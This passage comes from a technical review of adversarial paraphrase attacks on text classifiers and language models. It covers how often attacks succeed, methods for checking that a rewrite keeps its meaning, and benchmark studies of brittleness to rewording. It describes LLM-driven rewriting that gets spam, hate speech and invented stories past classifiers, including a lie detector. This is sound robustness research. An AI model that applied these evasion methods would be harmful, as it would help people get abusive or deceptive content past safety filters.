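| Spam in text messages | 51.5% | 25.3% | 63.5% | 74.0% |
| Spam, another dataset | 47.4% | 44.1% | 61.3% | 75.4% |
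| Hateful or offensive speech | 96.8% | 92.0% | 98.9% | 89.7% |
| Toxic comments | 75.0% | 75.0% | 86.0% | 60.0% |
| Fake news | 65.5% | 63.1% | 100% | 100% |

An earlier method, PromptAttack, asks a language model to alter the text in fixed ways, such as adding typos or replacing words with synonyms. It succeeded on at most 1.2% of the texts. This suggests that a language model needs some guidance to fool another one, though the methods also differ in how freely they can rewrite the text.

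On GPT-4o, the Dynamic Deceptor's additional roles made a large difference only for text-message spam, but they raised the cost from 1.5 to 7 cents per text. On Llama, the Static Deceptor seems better against spam, but Sultana and colleagues found that many of its successful messages were fragments of the originals. Llama's similarity check had accepted these fragments.

Shortening a spam message can remove the spam, and then the victim model's changed answer is correct. The very high success rate on hate speech raises the same doubt, because making a hateful message less hateful is an easy way to get it past a classifier. In a further test, where GPT-4o did the rewriting and checking and Llama was only the victim, success rates ranged from 48% to 93%.

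With so few rounds, these attacks need far fewer queries to the victim than the searches through vectors:

| Attack | What it observes | What it changes | Queries to the victim per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Label | Vector of the sentence | 100 per step, or about 2,600 for a distance of 0.26 |
| S2B2 | Probabilities | Vector of the sentence | Up to 1,000 |
| SPARTA | Marked region | Vector of the query | 3,200 |
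| Lei and colleagues | Probabilities, then gradients | Sentences, then words | Up to 150 for the sentence candidates of a ten-sentence text, plus word combinations |
| MAYA | Probabilities or labels | Phrases, from words to whole sentences | Fewer with the trained agent than with the full search |
| Sultana and colleagues | Label | The whole text | About ten |

The last row leaves out queries to the attacker's own models. These queries matter more to an attacker who mainly wants to limit spending than to one who mainly wants to avoid being noticed.

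### People and a language model against a lie detector

In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) gave people and a language model the same rewriting task. The victim was a ModernBERT classifier that distinguished true personal stories from invented ones with 78% accuracy. Each of 330 people rewrote one story to try to reverse the classifier's prediction. Llama 3.3, chosen because it was the most effective of three open models, also made 330 attempts.

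The classifier had judged all the stories correctly with at least 80% confidence. The attackers had to preserve the meaning and write natural, grammatical text within 20 words of the original length. After each change, they saw the classifier's new label and confidence. They stopped when the label changed or after ten changes.

Pfründer and colleagues excluded 37 people who failed attention checks and 52 of Llama's sequences that contained a text that was too short. Other participants then rated how realistically each story followed from a summary of the original. The people's rewrites scored below the originals, so the researchers removed the 70 with the lowest ratings. Llama's rewrites passed this test, and none were removed. That left 223 sequences by people and 278 by Llama.

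| | People | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Invented stories that the classifier then called true | 52.7% | 90.6% |
| True stories that the classifier then called invented | 52.2% | 4.2% |
| Average attempts to reach the largest effect, invented stories | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| Average attempts to reach the largest effect, true stories | 4.7 | 3.9 |

People did equally well in both directions, while Llama was very good at one and nearly useless at the other. The difference in attempts on true stories isn't statistically significant.

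The changes in wording fit this pattern. Psychologists expect memories of real events to contain more sensory and contextual detail and fewer words about thinking. People added such detail to invented stories and removed it from true ones, and did the reverse with words about thinking. Llama added detail and removed thinking words whatever the goal. Pfründer and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful and honest may leave them without a usable idea of how deceptive writing sounds. They didn't test this explanation, and another model or a prompt with examples might do better.

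These rewrites are unusual adversarial examples because readers can't confirm the correct label from the text. The label depends on whether the story was invented, which rewording doesn't change, but people detect lies only slightly better than chance. The researchers could therefore check that a rewrite kept the original meaning, but not that readers would still label it correctly.

A control experiment helps explain Llama's success with invented stories. When Pfründer and colleagues asked it for a plain paraphrase without mentioning deception, the classifier called 35.4% of the results true. When they told it to make the story seem true, its first attempt succeeded 53.8% of the time. With up to ten attempts and feedback after each one, the rate was 90.6%. Much of the first attempt's success therefore needs no attack strategy, and having a language model retell a lie may be enough to get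 it past this classifier.

The rise from 53.8% to 90.6% may come more from the repeated attempts than from the feedback. If every attempt had an independent 53.8% chance of success, at least one of three attempts would succeed about 90% of the time (1 − 0.462³). Some stories are harder than others, so repetition without feedback would probably need more attempts to reach that rate. To measure what the feedback contributes, the experiment would need another group with ten attempts and no access to the classifier's outputs.

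## Checking that a rewrite keeps the meaning and the label

If a model changes its answer after a sentence is rewritten, the new answer is a mistake only if the correct answer has stayed the same. An attack's success rate therefore means little without a check that the rewrites preserve the correct answer. Automatic checks are fast enough to run on every candidate, and most attacks use at least one as a filter. Human readers are more reliable but slower, so they usually check only a sample.

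### Shared words

An n-gram overlap test counts how many of the original's runs of *n* consecutive words also occur in the rewrite. SCPN's filter, for example, requires an overlap of at least 0.5. Morris and colleagues change "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" to "a winter's day" as an example of lost meaning. The altered line keeps seven of the eight words and five of the seven two-word runs, so it would easily pass.

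The test also rejects good paraphrases. "So, can we please get out of here?" and "So is it okay if we please go?" make the same request, but they share only three of their eight words and one two-word run. The pair comes from *Improving Paraphrase Detection with the Adversarial Paraphrasing Task* (2021), in which Nighojkar and Licato paid people to write paraphrases that looked as different from the original as possible. They also describe PAWS, a set of 108,000 sentence pairs with high word overlap, only some of which are paraphrases. Leading models scored 40% on its test questions before training on PAWS and 85% afterwards, so training can teach a detector to rely less on shared words.

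### Similarity scores

An embedding check, such as SCPN's other filter, accepts a rewrite if a sentence encoder gives it a vector close enough to the original's. Unlike word counting, this can recognise synonyms. The word-replacement attack TextFooler uses the method twice, first to compare the old and new words and then to compare the old and new sentences. It still turned a critic's praise for a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

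Part of the problem is that these encoders are benchmarked against human similarity ratings, and two sentences can be very similar but differ in the one word that determines the label. Morris and colleagues report that the Universal Sentence Encoder, which TextFooler uses, has a correlation of 0.782 with such ratings.

BLEURT, a similarity score from a BERT model trained on human ratings, has the same weakness. Scores usually fall between −2.2 and 1.1, and more similar sentences score higher. The table compares BLEURT with a test of whether each sentence entails the other, using sentence pairs from Nighojkar and Licato's paper. The last column is an interpretation of the sentences, not a result from their study.

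| Original | Rewrite | BLEURT | Entailment both ways, according to a model | Same meaning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Treatment successful." | "The treatment was succesful." | −0.871 | Yes | Yes |
| "Break a leg!" | "Fracture a leg!" | 0.408 | Yes | No |
| "A federal magistrate in Fort Lauderdale ordered him held without bail." | The same, with "Florida" after the city | 0.635 | No | Yes, to a reader who knows the city |
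| "Two years later, the insurance coverage would begin." | A statement that the cover will start "in two years" | 0.281 | Yes | Doubtful |

No threshold on BLEURT can accept the first pair and reject the second, because the worse paraphrase has the higher score.

### Entailment in both directions

Nighojkar and Licato propose that two sentences are paraphrases if and only if each entails the other. They take this from inferentialism, the philosophical view that a sentence's meaning lies in what follows from it and what it follows from. The test has three steps:

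1. Give an entailment model the original as the premise and the rewrite as the hypothesis.
2. Swap the two and ask again.
3. Accept the rewrite only if the model answers *entails* both times.

The second step catches lost information. For instance, it would reject "She went home" as a paraphrase of "She drove home". A similarity score is the same whichever sentence is the original.

The result depends on the entailment model, here a version of RoBERTa. It accepted "Fracture a leg!" because it failed to detect the idiom. It rejected the Fort Lauderdale pair because, according to Nighojkar and Licato, it lacked the information that the city is in Florida. That rejection may be correct under strict logic, since the original doesn't mention the state, so the test also needs a rule about how much background knowledge to assume. The insurance pair looks like another false acceptance, because "two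 years later" counts from some moment in the past, while "in two years" counts from now.

The definition also fits statements better than questions, which are neither true nor false. Nighojkar and Licato make the same point about the request to leave, although their model accepted it. For attacks on question-answering models, a better test would be whether both questions have the same answer.

Using an entailment model to check paraphrases can also be circular when the victim is an entailment model, because the two may share faults. BERT got every simple subject-object swap in HANS wrong. A checker with the same fault would label "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge" as entailing each other, and would accept the swap as a paraphrase.

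Nighojkar and Licato's own dataset shows what happens when people write for an automatic checker. A paraphrase earned up to a dollar, according to the formula

reward = *m* / (1 + e^(5*b*))²

where *m* is 1 if the model found entailment in both directions and 0 otherwise, and *b* is the BLEURT score. "The treatment was succesful." was therefore worth about 97 cents, although it only adds two words and a spelling mistake. Of 5,007 attempts, 53.1% passed both requirements.

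They then used the dataset to test a smaller RoBERTa model as a paraphrase detector. The correlation between its predictions and the correct labels (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) rose from 0.218 after ordinary training to 0.525 after they added their adversarial pairs to the training data. But those labels came from the entailment model, so the improvement partly reflects closer imitation of that model, including its mistakes. In a companion paper, *Mutual Implication as a Measure of Textual Equivalence* (2021), they recommend the test as a complement to other measures and discuss its limitations.

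### Language models as judges

A large language model can judge whether a rewrite is a valid paraphrase of the original sentence. In 2025, Zinkovich and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B as judges on 310 image queries rewritten by SPARTA and its competitors, and also labelled the rewrites by hand. Precision is the share of accepted rewrites that people considered valid, and recall is the share of valid rewrites that the judge accepted.

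| Judge | Precision | Recall | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, short prompt | 48.0% | 96.4% | 61% |
| Qwen3, detailed prompt with examples | 53.0% | 94.6% | 68% |
| Qwen3, detailed prompt and two filters | 67.1% | 84.7% | 80% |
| Llama, short prompt | 63.4% | 64.0% | 74% |
| Llama, short prompt and two filters | 79.8% | 60.4% | 80% |

Zinkovich and colleagues report precision and recall but not agreement. Their recall figures are possible only if people judged 111 of the 310 rewrites valid, and the agreement rates in the last column are calculated using that number. With the short prompt, Qwen3 accepted about 223 rewrites, twice as many as people did. A judge that rejected every rewrite would have agreed with people 64% of the time, slightly more often than Qwen3 did.

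Some of the disagreement has little to do with meaning, because the researchers counted a rewrite as invalid if it changed the capitalisation or final punctuation, and the language models often overlooked these changes. One of the two filters checks for them, and the other requires a high embedding similarity. The unfiltered figures therefore understate how well the models judge meaning.

The judges also wrongly accepted rewrites that were as unclear as riddles. One attack replaced the query "the youngest person" with a long instruction to imagine everyone in the picture lined up by date of birth and find whoever stood nearest the start. It replaced "the sauce" with a description of a somewhat fluid component that was neither the main ingredient nor the garnish, which could also describe oil or dressing.

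Zinkovich and colleagues chose the filtered Qwen3 judge because it had the highest F1 score, 0.749, which combines precision and recall. Precision arguably matters more for measuring an attack, because accepting an invalid rewrite can make the victim model appear to have a fault it doesn't have, whereas rejecting a valid one makes the attack look slightly weaker. By that standard, the filtered Llama judge would have been the better choice, since about one in five of the rewrites it accepted were invalid, compared with one in three for Qwen3.

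These are open models from 2024 and 2025, tested on short queries about images, so stronger models may agree with people more often. The results are still a reason to compare any new judge with human labels before relying on it.

### Filter errors after a search

Even when most of the rewrites that pass a filter are valid, most of the resulting adversarial examples can be invalid. Suppose 1,000 rewrites pass a filter and 900 of them are valid. The victim model gets 45 (5%) of the valid ones wrong. It also changes its answer on 60 of the 100 invalid ones, often because the new answer is correct. The attack reports 105 successes, but only 45 of them (43%) are valid.

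An adversarial search tends to select rewrites that change the meaning, because it keeps trying candidates until one changes the model's answer, and a rewrite with a different meaning is more likely to do that. Researchers therefore need to measure validity on the successful examples, since a sample of all the paraphrases would overestimate it.

Morris and colleagues measured how much the success of two attacks, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, depended on weak filters. Both attacks replace words with supposed synonyms. People rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning, and Morris and colleagues set 4, "agree", as the minimum. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70.

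They then kept TextFooler's search but tightened its constraints, using human ratings to choose the new thresholds. They raised the minimum cosine similarity to 0.9 between the original and replacement words and to 0.98 between the original and rewritten sentences, and they used LanguageTool, a grammar checker, to reject rewrites that introduced new errors. The target in each case was a BERT classifier.

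| Dataset | Meaning rating, before → after | Attack success, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 3.41 → 4.06 | 85.0% → 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 3.05 → 3.94 | 93.2% → 5.3% |
| Single sentences from film reviews | 3.37 → 4.18 | 86.6% → 10.6% |
| SNLI entailment | not rated | 94.5% → 7.2% |
| MNLI entailment | not rated | 95.1% → 14.8% |

The attack success rate fell by 71 to 88 percentage points, and the Yelp rewrites still rated just below the minimum. Some of the lost successes were probably valid, because strict thresholds also reject good rewrites. But most of the original successes depended on replacements that readers would not accept as synonyms.

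Lenient constraints had also misled researchers about which attack was better. TextFooler's reported success rate was higher than GeneticAttack's, but it required a cosine similarity of only 0.5 between words, while GeneticAttack required 0.75. When Morris and colleagues gave both searches the same constraints, GeneticAttack succeeded slightly more often, at 12.0% against 10.6% under the strict constraints, but it needed about 4,400 queries per text, compared with 27 for TextFooler.

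Sentence-level attacks might not lose as much. Removing only the word threshold brought success back to between 53% and 87%, compared with between 23% and 45% when only the sentence threshold was removed. The word threshold therefore mattered more, and it has no equivalent for a fully reworded sentence, where no single new word replaces a particular old one. Morris and colleagues leave open how well BERT would withstand paraphrases that strictly preserve meaning.

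### Human relabelling

The most direct way to check the label is to show people the rewritten text, ask them to label it, and compare their answer with the original label. To check the meaning, Morris and colleagues recommend asking separately whether the rewrite preserves it, rather than whether the two sentences are similar, because readers may call sentences "similar" when they differ in only a few words, even if those words change the meaning.

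A rewrite can keep the label but change the meaning, which makes it a valid adversarial example for sentiment but a poor paraphrase. One of SCPN's successful attacks does this to a review that praises characters who are "often very creatively constructed from figure to backstory". In the rewrite, they are "often built from memory to backstory". This drops the praise for creativity and makes little sense, but the sentence still calls the characters interesting, so a reader would probably label it positive.

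Relabelling can also overstate validity when there are only two labels, because a reader who guesses at an unreadable rewrite will match the original label half of the time. Careless readers' errors, however, make valid rewrites look invalid.

Iyyer and colleagues had three crowdworkers label each of 100 adversarial examples per system and task. On the sentiment dataset SST, 77.1% of SCPN's examples kept their label, compared with 68.1% for back-translation. On the entailment dataset SICK, back-translation did better, with 81.0% against 77.7%. With samples of 100, each figure has a margin of roughly eight points either way, so neither difference is conclusive. It is clearer that around a quarter of the apparent errors may not have been errors. Morris and colleagues classed such systems as meeting the meaning constraint, reasoning that paraphrases preserve meaning by definition, but paraphrase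 models often produce sentences that aren't paraphrases.

Wang and colleagues compared readers' performance on original texts and on texts altered by T3's added sentences. They used 100 pairs of texts for each task and took a majority vote.

| Readers' score | Original | T3, root version | T3, word version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, accuracy | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Questions, F1 | 90.99 | 81.78 | 82.90 |

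Wang and colleagues conclude that the added sentences barely affect people. They note that most of the wrong answers were not the fake answer, and they attribute part of the drop in scores to breaking ties between answers at random. When they instead chose the tied answer closer to the correct one, F1 on the word version rose from 82.90 to 89.17.

This correction is too generous, because it uses the correct answer to settle the vote. Wang and colleagues also don't report applying it to the original texts, whose score might have risen too. The sentiment result is harder to dismiss. The 13-point drop is more than a quarter of the distance from 0.95 to 0.50, the score expected from guessing between two labels, and they offer no separate explanation for it beyond the texts' extra length.

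The T3 paper also says that T3 confuses people less than Jia and Liang's AddSent attack, which lowered human F1 by about 13 points. But that drop was measured on the worst of up to five versions of each paragraph. With one version per paragraph, as in T3's test, the drop was 3.4 points.

Far fewer examples passed human review in *Adversarial GLUE*. Wang, Xu and colleagues report that at least four of five annotators chose the original label for only about 10% of the automatically generated examples. The rest had either changed in meaning or misled the annotators too.

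The strict voting rule can't explain such a low figure by itself. If each annotator independently gave the original label 77% of the time, as SCPN's readers did on average, at least four of five would agree with it in about 67% of cases. The selection of examples probably explains more of the difference. The annotators apparently saw only examples that had already fooled three victim models, and a rewrite whose correct label has changed is likely to be counted as fooling all three.

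Wang, Xu and colleagues warn that wrong labels lead researchers to underestimate robustness. But the models still didn't look robust after the mislabeled examples were removed. ELECTRA, one of the strongest models they tested, averaged 93.16 on the ordinary test and 41.69 on the filtered adversarial one. The lower score is also weak evidence of how models handle ordinary rewording, because the automatic part of the test consists of examples chosen for their success against similar models. SCPN, T3 and a set of handwritten rules contributed only 672 of its 4,978 examples.

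### Correcting the break rate

SCPN's break rates can be corrected for invalid examples by multiplying them by the validity.

| | SCPN, SST | Back-translation, SST | SCPN, SICK | Back-translation, SICK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break rate | 41.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% | 20.4% |
| Validity | 77.1% | 68.1% | 77.7% | 81.0% |
| Product | 32% | 14% | 26% | 17% |

SCPN keeps its lead on both tasks. The products are only approximate because the break rate is the share of original sentences with at least one harmful rewrite, while validity is a share of the rewrites. If a sentence has three harmful rewrites and each has an independent 77.1% chance of being valid, the chance that at least one is valid is 1 − 0.229³, or 98.8%, so multiplying by 77.1% discounts such sentences too heavily.

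Multiplying the share of sentences that break by the validity rate can also remove too little. For example, 30 of 100 sentences might break, ten with seven harmful rewrites each, all valid, and twenty with one each, all invalid. Then 70 of the 90 rewrites are valid, or 78%, and the product is 23%, but only 10% of the sentences have a valid adversarial example. To get an exact figure, readers would have to check every harmful rewrite of each sampled sentence.

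The other correction is for the number of attempts. SCPN tried ten templates per sentence. If the attempts were independent and each had the same chance *p* of causing an error, then

1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰ = 0.418

and *p* = 1 − 0.582^(1/10), or about 5.3%. For back-translation on the same dataset, *p* is about 2.2%. Applying the same formula to the corrected figures of 32% and 14% lowers these to about 3.8% and 1.5%.

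Rewrites of the same sentence are not independent, since a sentence that the model barely got right is easy to break in several ways. With ten attempts per sentence, the average error rate per attempt could be as low as 4.2%, if every broken sentence broke only once, or as high as 41.8%, if every broken sentence broke each time. The filters also discarded some rewrites, which would raise the rate among the rest. Iyyer and colleagues don't report the rate per attempt.

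The break rate describes the risk from an attacker fairly well, because an attacker can try ten versions and needs only one to work. An ordinary user phrases a sentence once, so the rate per attempt is closer to what that user would experience. At 5%, that rate would also be well below the SST classifier's error rate on unaltered sentences, which was about 17%.

### Must an adversarial example read naturally?

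Researchers disagree about whether preserving the meaning is enough. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) treats correct grammar as essential to an effective attack, because a grammar checker can easily detect errors. Wang and colleagues similarly suggest that a language model could screen for unnatural sentences, which would catch many of the sentences T3 generates.

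Morris and colleagues provide some evidence for this view. LanguageTool found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of GeneticAttack's, and some kinds of error were rare in human writing. For instance, it found "a" or "an" before a plural noun 294 times in the altered texts and 20 times in the originals. Because people make these errors too, a system that rejected every text with an error would also turn away many honest users.

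Morris and colleagues argue that the requirements depend on the situation. Someone who wants to get a copied essay past a plagiarism checker needs correct grammar, because a teacher will read it. A person distributing an illegal PDF doesn't need the text to look untouched, because readers know the uploader altered it to avoid detection and don't mind as long as they can understand it. What looks suspicious also varies, since a sentence that fits a young child's homework may stand out in an academic paper.

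The argument for natural text is much stronger for debugging. A developer wants to find errors that users will encounter, and users write "What's" for "What is" or add a second question mark. They are unlikely to ask for the youngest person in a picture by describing a queue in order of birth. A model that fails on that riddle may have a real weakness, but fixing it would help few people. A spammer, however, could use this kind of rewrite if recipients still understood the offer.

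Requiring correct grammar may lower an attack's success rate only slightly. When Morris and colleagues removed the grammar check from their strict version of TextFooler but kept the two meaning thresholds, success rose by only 0.5 to 1.8 percentage points, apparently because most ungrammatical replacements had already failed those thresholds. Natural style is harder to achieve than correct grammar. Readers could still tell the strict version's sentences from real ones 58.8% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the original TextFooler and 50% for guessing.

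## How brittle current language models are to rewording

SCPN's break rates come from tests on small recurrent networks from 2018. To test current language models, researchers usually paraphrase questions from an established benchmark and check whether the models still answer correctly. Most of these studies don't search for rewrites that make the model fail, so we can't compare their results directly with break rates.

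### Three kinds of test

An average-case test replaces each question with one paraphrase and compares accuracy before and after. A consistency test asks each question in several wordings and counts how often the answers differ. A worst-case test searches for a wording the model gets wrong and counts a question as correct only if the search finds none.

A model can have high average accuracy across wordings but low accuracy on the worst wording of each question. Suppose two models answer 100 questions in ten wordings each. Model A gets 90 questions right in every wording and gives the same wrong answer to every wording of the other 10. Model B gets each question right in nine wordings and wrong in one. Both average 90%, but on the worst wording of each question, Model A scores 90% and Model B scores 0%.

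| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected accuracy with one random wording per question | 90% | 90% |
| Pairs of wordings that get the same answer | 100% | 80% |
| Questions with the same answer in all ten wordings | 100% | 0% |
| Questions right in all ten wordings | 90% | 0% |

An attacker with ten tries would find an error by Model B on every question. The two middle rows both measure consistency, but they give very different impressions of Model B.

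Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, measure this difference by splitting the variance of a model's results. If *Y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

Var(*Y*) = V_item + V_prompt

V_item is the variance between questions in the share of wordings that the model gets right, and V_prompt is the average variance between wordings of the same question. The brittleness score is V_prompt divided by the total variance, which is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for both models in the example. The score is 0% for Model A, because all of its variance is V_item, and 100% for Model B, because all of its variance is V_prompt.

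Worst-case tests are also the most sensitive to bad paraphrases. If 2% of paraphrases change the correct answer, a model that never makes a mistake loses about 2 points in an average-case test but about 18 points (1 − 0.98¹⁰) in a worst-case test with ten independent paraphrases per question.

### 34 models and 265,000 paraphrases

Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, tested 34 models on almost 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks, including MMLU, which covers 57 subjects from history to computer science. GPT-4o mini wrote five paraphrases of each question, and the answer options stayed the same. The researchers always took the model's most probable answer, so random sampling can't explain why a model answered differently when a question was reworded. Most of the models date from 2024, including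 the highest-scoring ones.

On average, a model gave the same answer to all six wordings of 70% to 85% of the questions, and at least two different answers to the other 15% to 30%. If the paraphrases are valid, at most one of those answers can be right, so the model got at least one wording of each of these questions wrong, in addition to any questions to which it gave the same wrong answer every time.

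Models were usually less accurate on paraphrased questions. On MMLU, 28 models did worse than on the original wording, 5 did about as well, and 1 did better. These counts show the direction of the change but little about its size, because a very small drop can count as worse. Lunardi and colleagues created 1,000 versions of each benchmark by picking a random wording for each question, and they treated a model as unaffected if its original score fell within the middle half of the resulting scores. That range is very narrow with about 14,000 test questions. If a fifth of the questions depend on the wording and the model gets those right half of the time, the range extends only about 0.13 percentage points either side of the median, so a drop of 0.2 points would count as worse.

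The average drop seems to have been small. Across all the models, accuracy was 54% on both the first and the last paraphrase. Accuracy on the original questions averages 59% if each benchmark has equal weight and 55% if each question does. Lunardi and colleagues don't specify which average the 54% is, so the drop could be anywhere from about one to five points.

They also did not check the paraphrases by hand, leaving that for future work. They argue that the paraphrases must be sound because the number of different answers rises steadily as they add more wordings. But adding a wording can never lower this number, whether the wording is faithful or not. They also found nearly the same pattern when they added the paraphrases in reverse order. This suggests that the early and late paraphrases are of similar quality, but both could be flawed.

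### GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5

Romanou and colleagues tested two commercial frontier models from 2025 and six open models on six multiple-choice benchmarks. They used GPT-4o to paraphrase the questions by changing the words, changing the syntax, or rewriting freely. They also tried typos and other word-level changes, and added spaces, quotation marks or line breaks to the prompts. The table gives the drop in accuracy for the most harmful change of each type, in percentage points, averaged over the benchmarks.

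| Model | Paraphrase | Word-level changes | Padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.38 | 6.49 | 1.87 |
| GPT-5 | 5.66 | 9.32 | 0.77 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.49 | 7.54 | 5.41 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.60 | 8.50 | 16.47 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 1.18 | 9.27 | 7.17 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.88 | 7.49 | 6.65 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.01 | 7.08 | 10.51 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.00 | 9.42 | 21.61 |

Seven of the eight models lost little or no accuracy under paraphrasing. The paper's headline figure, a loss of up to about 21%, matches the effect of padding on Llama 3.1 8B. Word-level changes also hurt every model's performance much more than paraphrasing did.

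GPT-5 is the exception, and the reason isn't clear. The researchers ran it with minimal reasoning, which they say is common in evaluations because of the cost, and its performance might drop less with more reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5's performance dropped very little on the same paraphrases.

Romanou and colleagues offer two explanations for the small effect on the other models. The models may be robust to paraphrase, or GPT-4o may have made the questions easier by rewording them in the standard language that language models handle best. If models did better on text from related models, GPT-5 should have benefited the most, since OpenAI makes both it and GPT-4o, but its performance fell the most. The standard-language explanation is harder to rule out without paraphrases written by people.

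The checks on these paraphrases were better than those in the larger study. Three AI experts rated the paraphrases from 1 to 5, and about 98% of the ratings were 4 or 5. The paper also reports that 99.8% of altered questions kept all the information needed to answer them, but this figure comes from a separate check of questions with typos, deleted words, and split or merged words.

Accuracy can fall only slightly even when many answers change. If a paraphrase turns 5% of a model's answers from right to wrong and 4.6% from wrong to right, accuracy falls by only 0.4 points. The brittleness score counts changes in both directions. It was around 50% for most of the open models and above 25% for the commercial ones, but it combines all the types of prompt change, so we can't use it to work out how much of the instability comes from paraphrase. The researchers ran each prompt only once, and they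 acknowledge that some of the instability may come from random differences between runs.

A model's output can vary considerably even when the input is identical. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) analysed 8,000 runs of four models working as agents, which carry out a task through a series of actions. Even the most consistent, Claude Sonnet 4.5, produced 2.3 different sequences of actions on average from identical input. A multiple-choice answer leaves less room for variation, but any consistency test that samples its answers should also repeat the original wording several times. Only disagreement beyond that found among the repeats can be due to the paraphrase.

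### Is the original score too high?

Memorisation could also explain a drop in accuracy after paraphrasing. Benchmark questions often end up in training data, and a model may recall the answer to a familiar wording without being able to work it out. In that case, the original score overstates the model's ability, and the score on the paraphrased questions is a better measure of it.

*LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) proposes testing models with paraphrased questions. Two models with 7 billion parameters, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, were less accurate on paraphrased science questions from the ARC benchmark than on the originals. The study describes the drop as a sign of remaining memorisation or brittleness, but the drop alone can't show which. A fairer test would compare it with the drop on new questions that the models can't have seen.

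Lunardi and colleagues also checked whether a benchmark's age mattered, since older benchmarks have had more time to enter training data. More models did worse on paraphrases of older benchmarks, but across only six benchmarks the correlation was weak (−0.33) and not statistically significant.

### Are larger models steadier?

*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) tested six versions of Qwen 3, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on four datasets. It provides the cleanest comparison of model sizes because all its models belong to one family. Larger versions were more accurate and changed their answers less often across paraphrases. Letting the models reason at length before answering improved both measures, but many answers still changed.

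The three Qwen models in *Brittlebench* fit this pattern, with paraphrase losses of 1.18, 0.60 and 0.49 points from the smallest to the largest. The other models don't fit it: Llama 3.1 8B lost nothing, while GPT-5 was more accurate than the open models but lost more than any of them. Larger models within a family seem to lose less, but size doesn't reliably predict which of two unrelated models will lose less.

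In Lunardi and colleagues' study, accuracy and consistency rose together among models with more than 15 billion parameters (a correlation of 0.79). Among smaller models, the less accurate ones tended to be more consistent (a correlation of −0.51), probably because some gave answers that didn't depend on the questions. The six lowest-scoring models have almost identical scores on every benchmark, between 22% and 27%, as they would if each always chose the same option number. Such a model is perfectly consistent and can't lose accuracy when someone rewords a question. If these six are among the 34 models in the MMLU count, nearly every model whose answers did depend on the questions may have lost accuracy.

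The evidence on reasoning is also mixed. When Lunardi and colleagues asked models to reason five times and took a majority vote, accuracy usually rose by less than 3%, and consistency fell by about 7%. Most of these models had no special training for reasoning, unlike Qwen 3. Romanou and colleagues tested reasoning with Claude Opus 4.5, but only against word-level changes. Reasoning reduced the accuracy loss from 2.79 to 2.38 points.

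### Rankings

People often use benchmarks to decide which of several models is best, so a drop in scores does little harm if it affects every model equally. The two large studies seem to disagree about whether the ranking changes. Lunardi and colleagues found that rankings stayed stable, while Romanou and colleagues report that a single change to the prompts altered the ranking in 63% of cases.

Much of the disagreement comes from how the studies count changes in ranking. Lunardi and colleagues used Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap. Their values were all above 0.9, so fewer than 5% of pairs swapped. But 34 models form 561 pairs, so a tau of 0.9 still allows about 28 swaps. Romanou and colleagues compared six open models and counted any swap as a change. By that standard, a ranking of 34 models with a tau of 0.9 has also changed. Their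 63% figure also covers all types of change to the prompt, and padding with quotation marks or line breaks disturbed the order the most.

Rewording can also affect reward models, which score a model's answers during training so that it learns to produce high-scoring ones. *reWordBench* (2025) tested whether reward models still prefer the better of two answers after the text has been reworded or otherwise transformed. Their accuracy often dropped substantially, in many cases to below random guessing, and their ranking changed. Transformations designed to be adversarial usually caused larger drops, but some natural ones also caused large drops.

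### A 76-point drop without a search

The largest accuracy drop from paraphrasing in recent work was in much smaller models. In *Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models*, Alajmi, Salman and Ahmad (2026) attacked five BERT-type classifiers that label Arabic tweets as positive or negative. Most of their attacks altered each tweet separately for each classifier, but the paraphrase attack used the same set of paraphrases on all five. The paraphrases lowered accuracy by an average of 76 percentage points.

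| Classifier | Original tweets | Paraphrases | Paraphrases, after adversarial training | Reversed labels needed to explain the drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AraBERT | 94% | 14% | 52.3% | 91% |
| MARBERT | 99% | 14% | 62.4% | 87% |
| CaMeLBERT | 95% | 22% | 67.3% | 81% |
| mBERT | 87% | 28% | 60.6% | 80% |
| XLM-T | 94% | 11% | 48.4% | 94% |

These results are hard to explain if the paraphrases were faithful. A single paraphrase flipped more answers than SCPN did with ten attempts per sentence. Accuracy also fell far below 50%, which is roughly what guessing would give. Removing all the sentiment from the tweets should have lowered accuracy only to about that level.

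Could the paraphrases have changed the correct labels? The last column of the table, which isn't from the study, tests this idea. It assumes that each classifier remained as accurate as before and that a share *q* of the tweets changed from positive to negative or the reverse. If *a* is the original accuracy, the measured accuracy should then be

*a*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *a*)*q*

For MARBERT, *a* is 0.99 and the result is 0.14, so *q* is 87%. An ordinary paraphraser wouldn't reverse the sentiment of that many tweets, so changed labels can't be the whole explanation.

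A combination of causes is more likely. Alajmi and colleagues paraphrased the tweets with a summarisation model, which is designed to leave things out, and tweets are already short. A tweet without its emotional words may look neutral, and the classifiers may assign most neutral text to the same label. If most of the test tweets had the other label, accuracy would fall well below 50%. An error in matching the paraphrases to their labels would have a similar effect. Accuracy for each label would help decide between these explanations, but the study doesn't report it.

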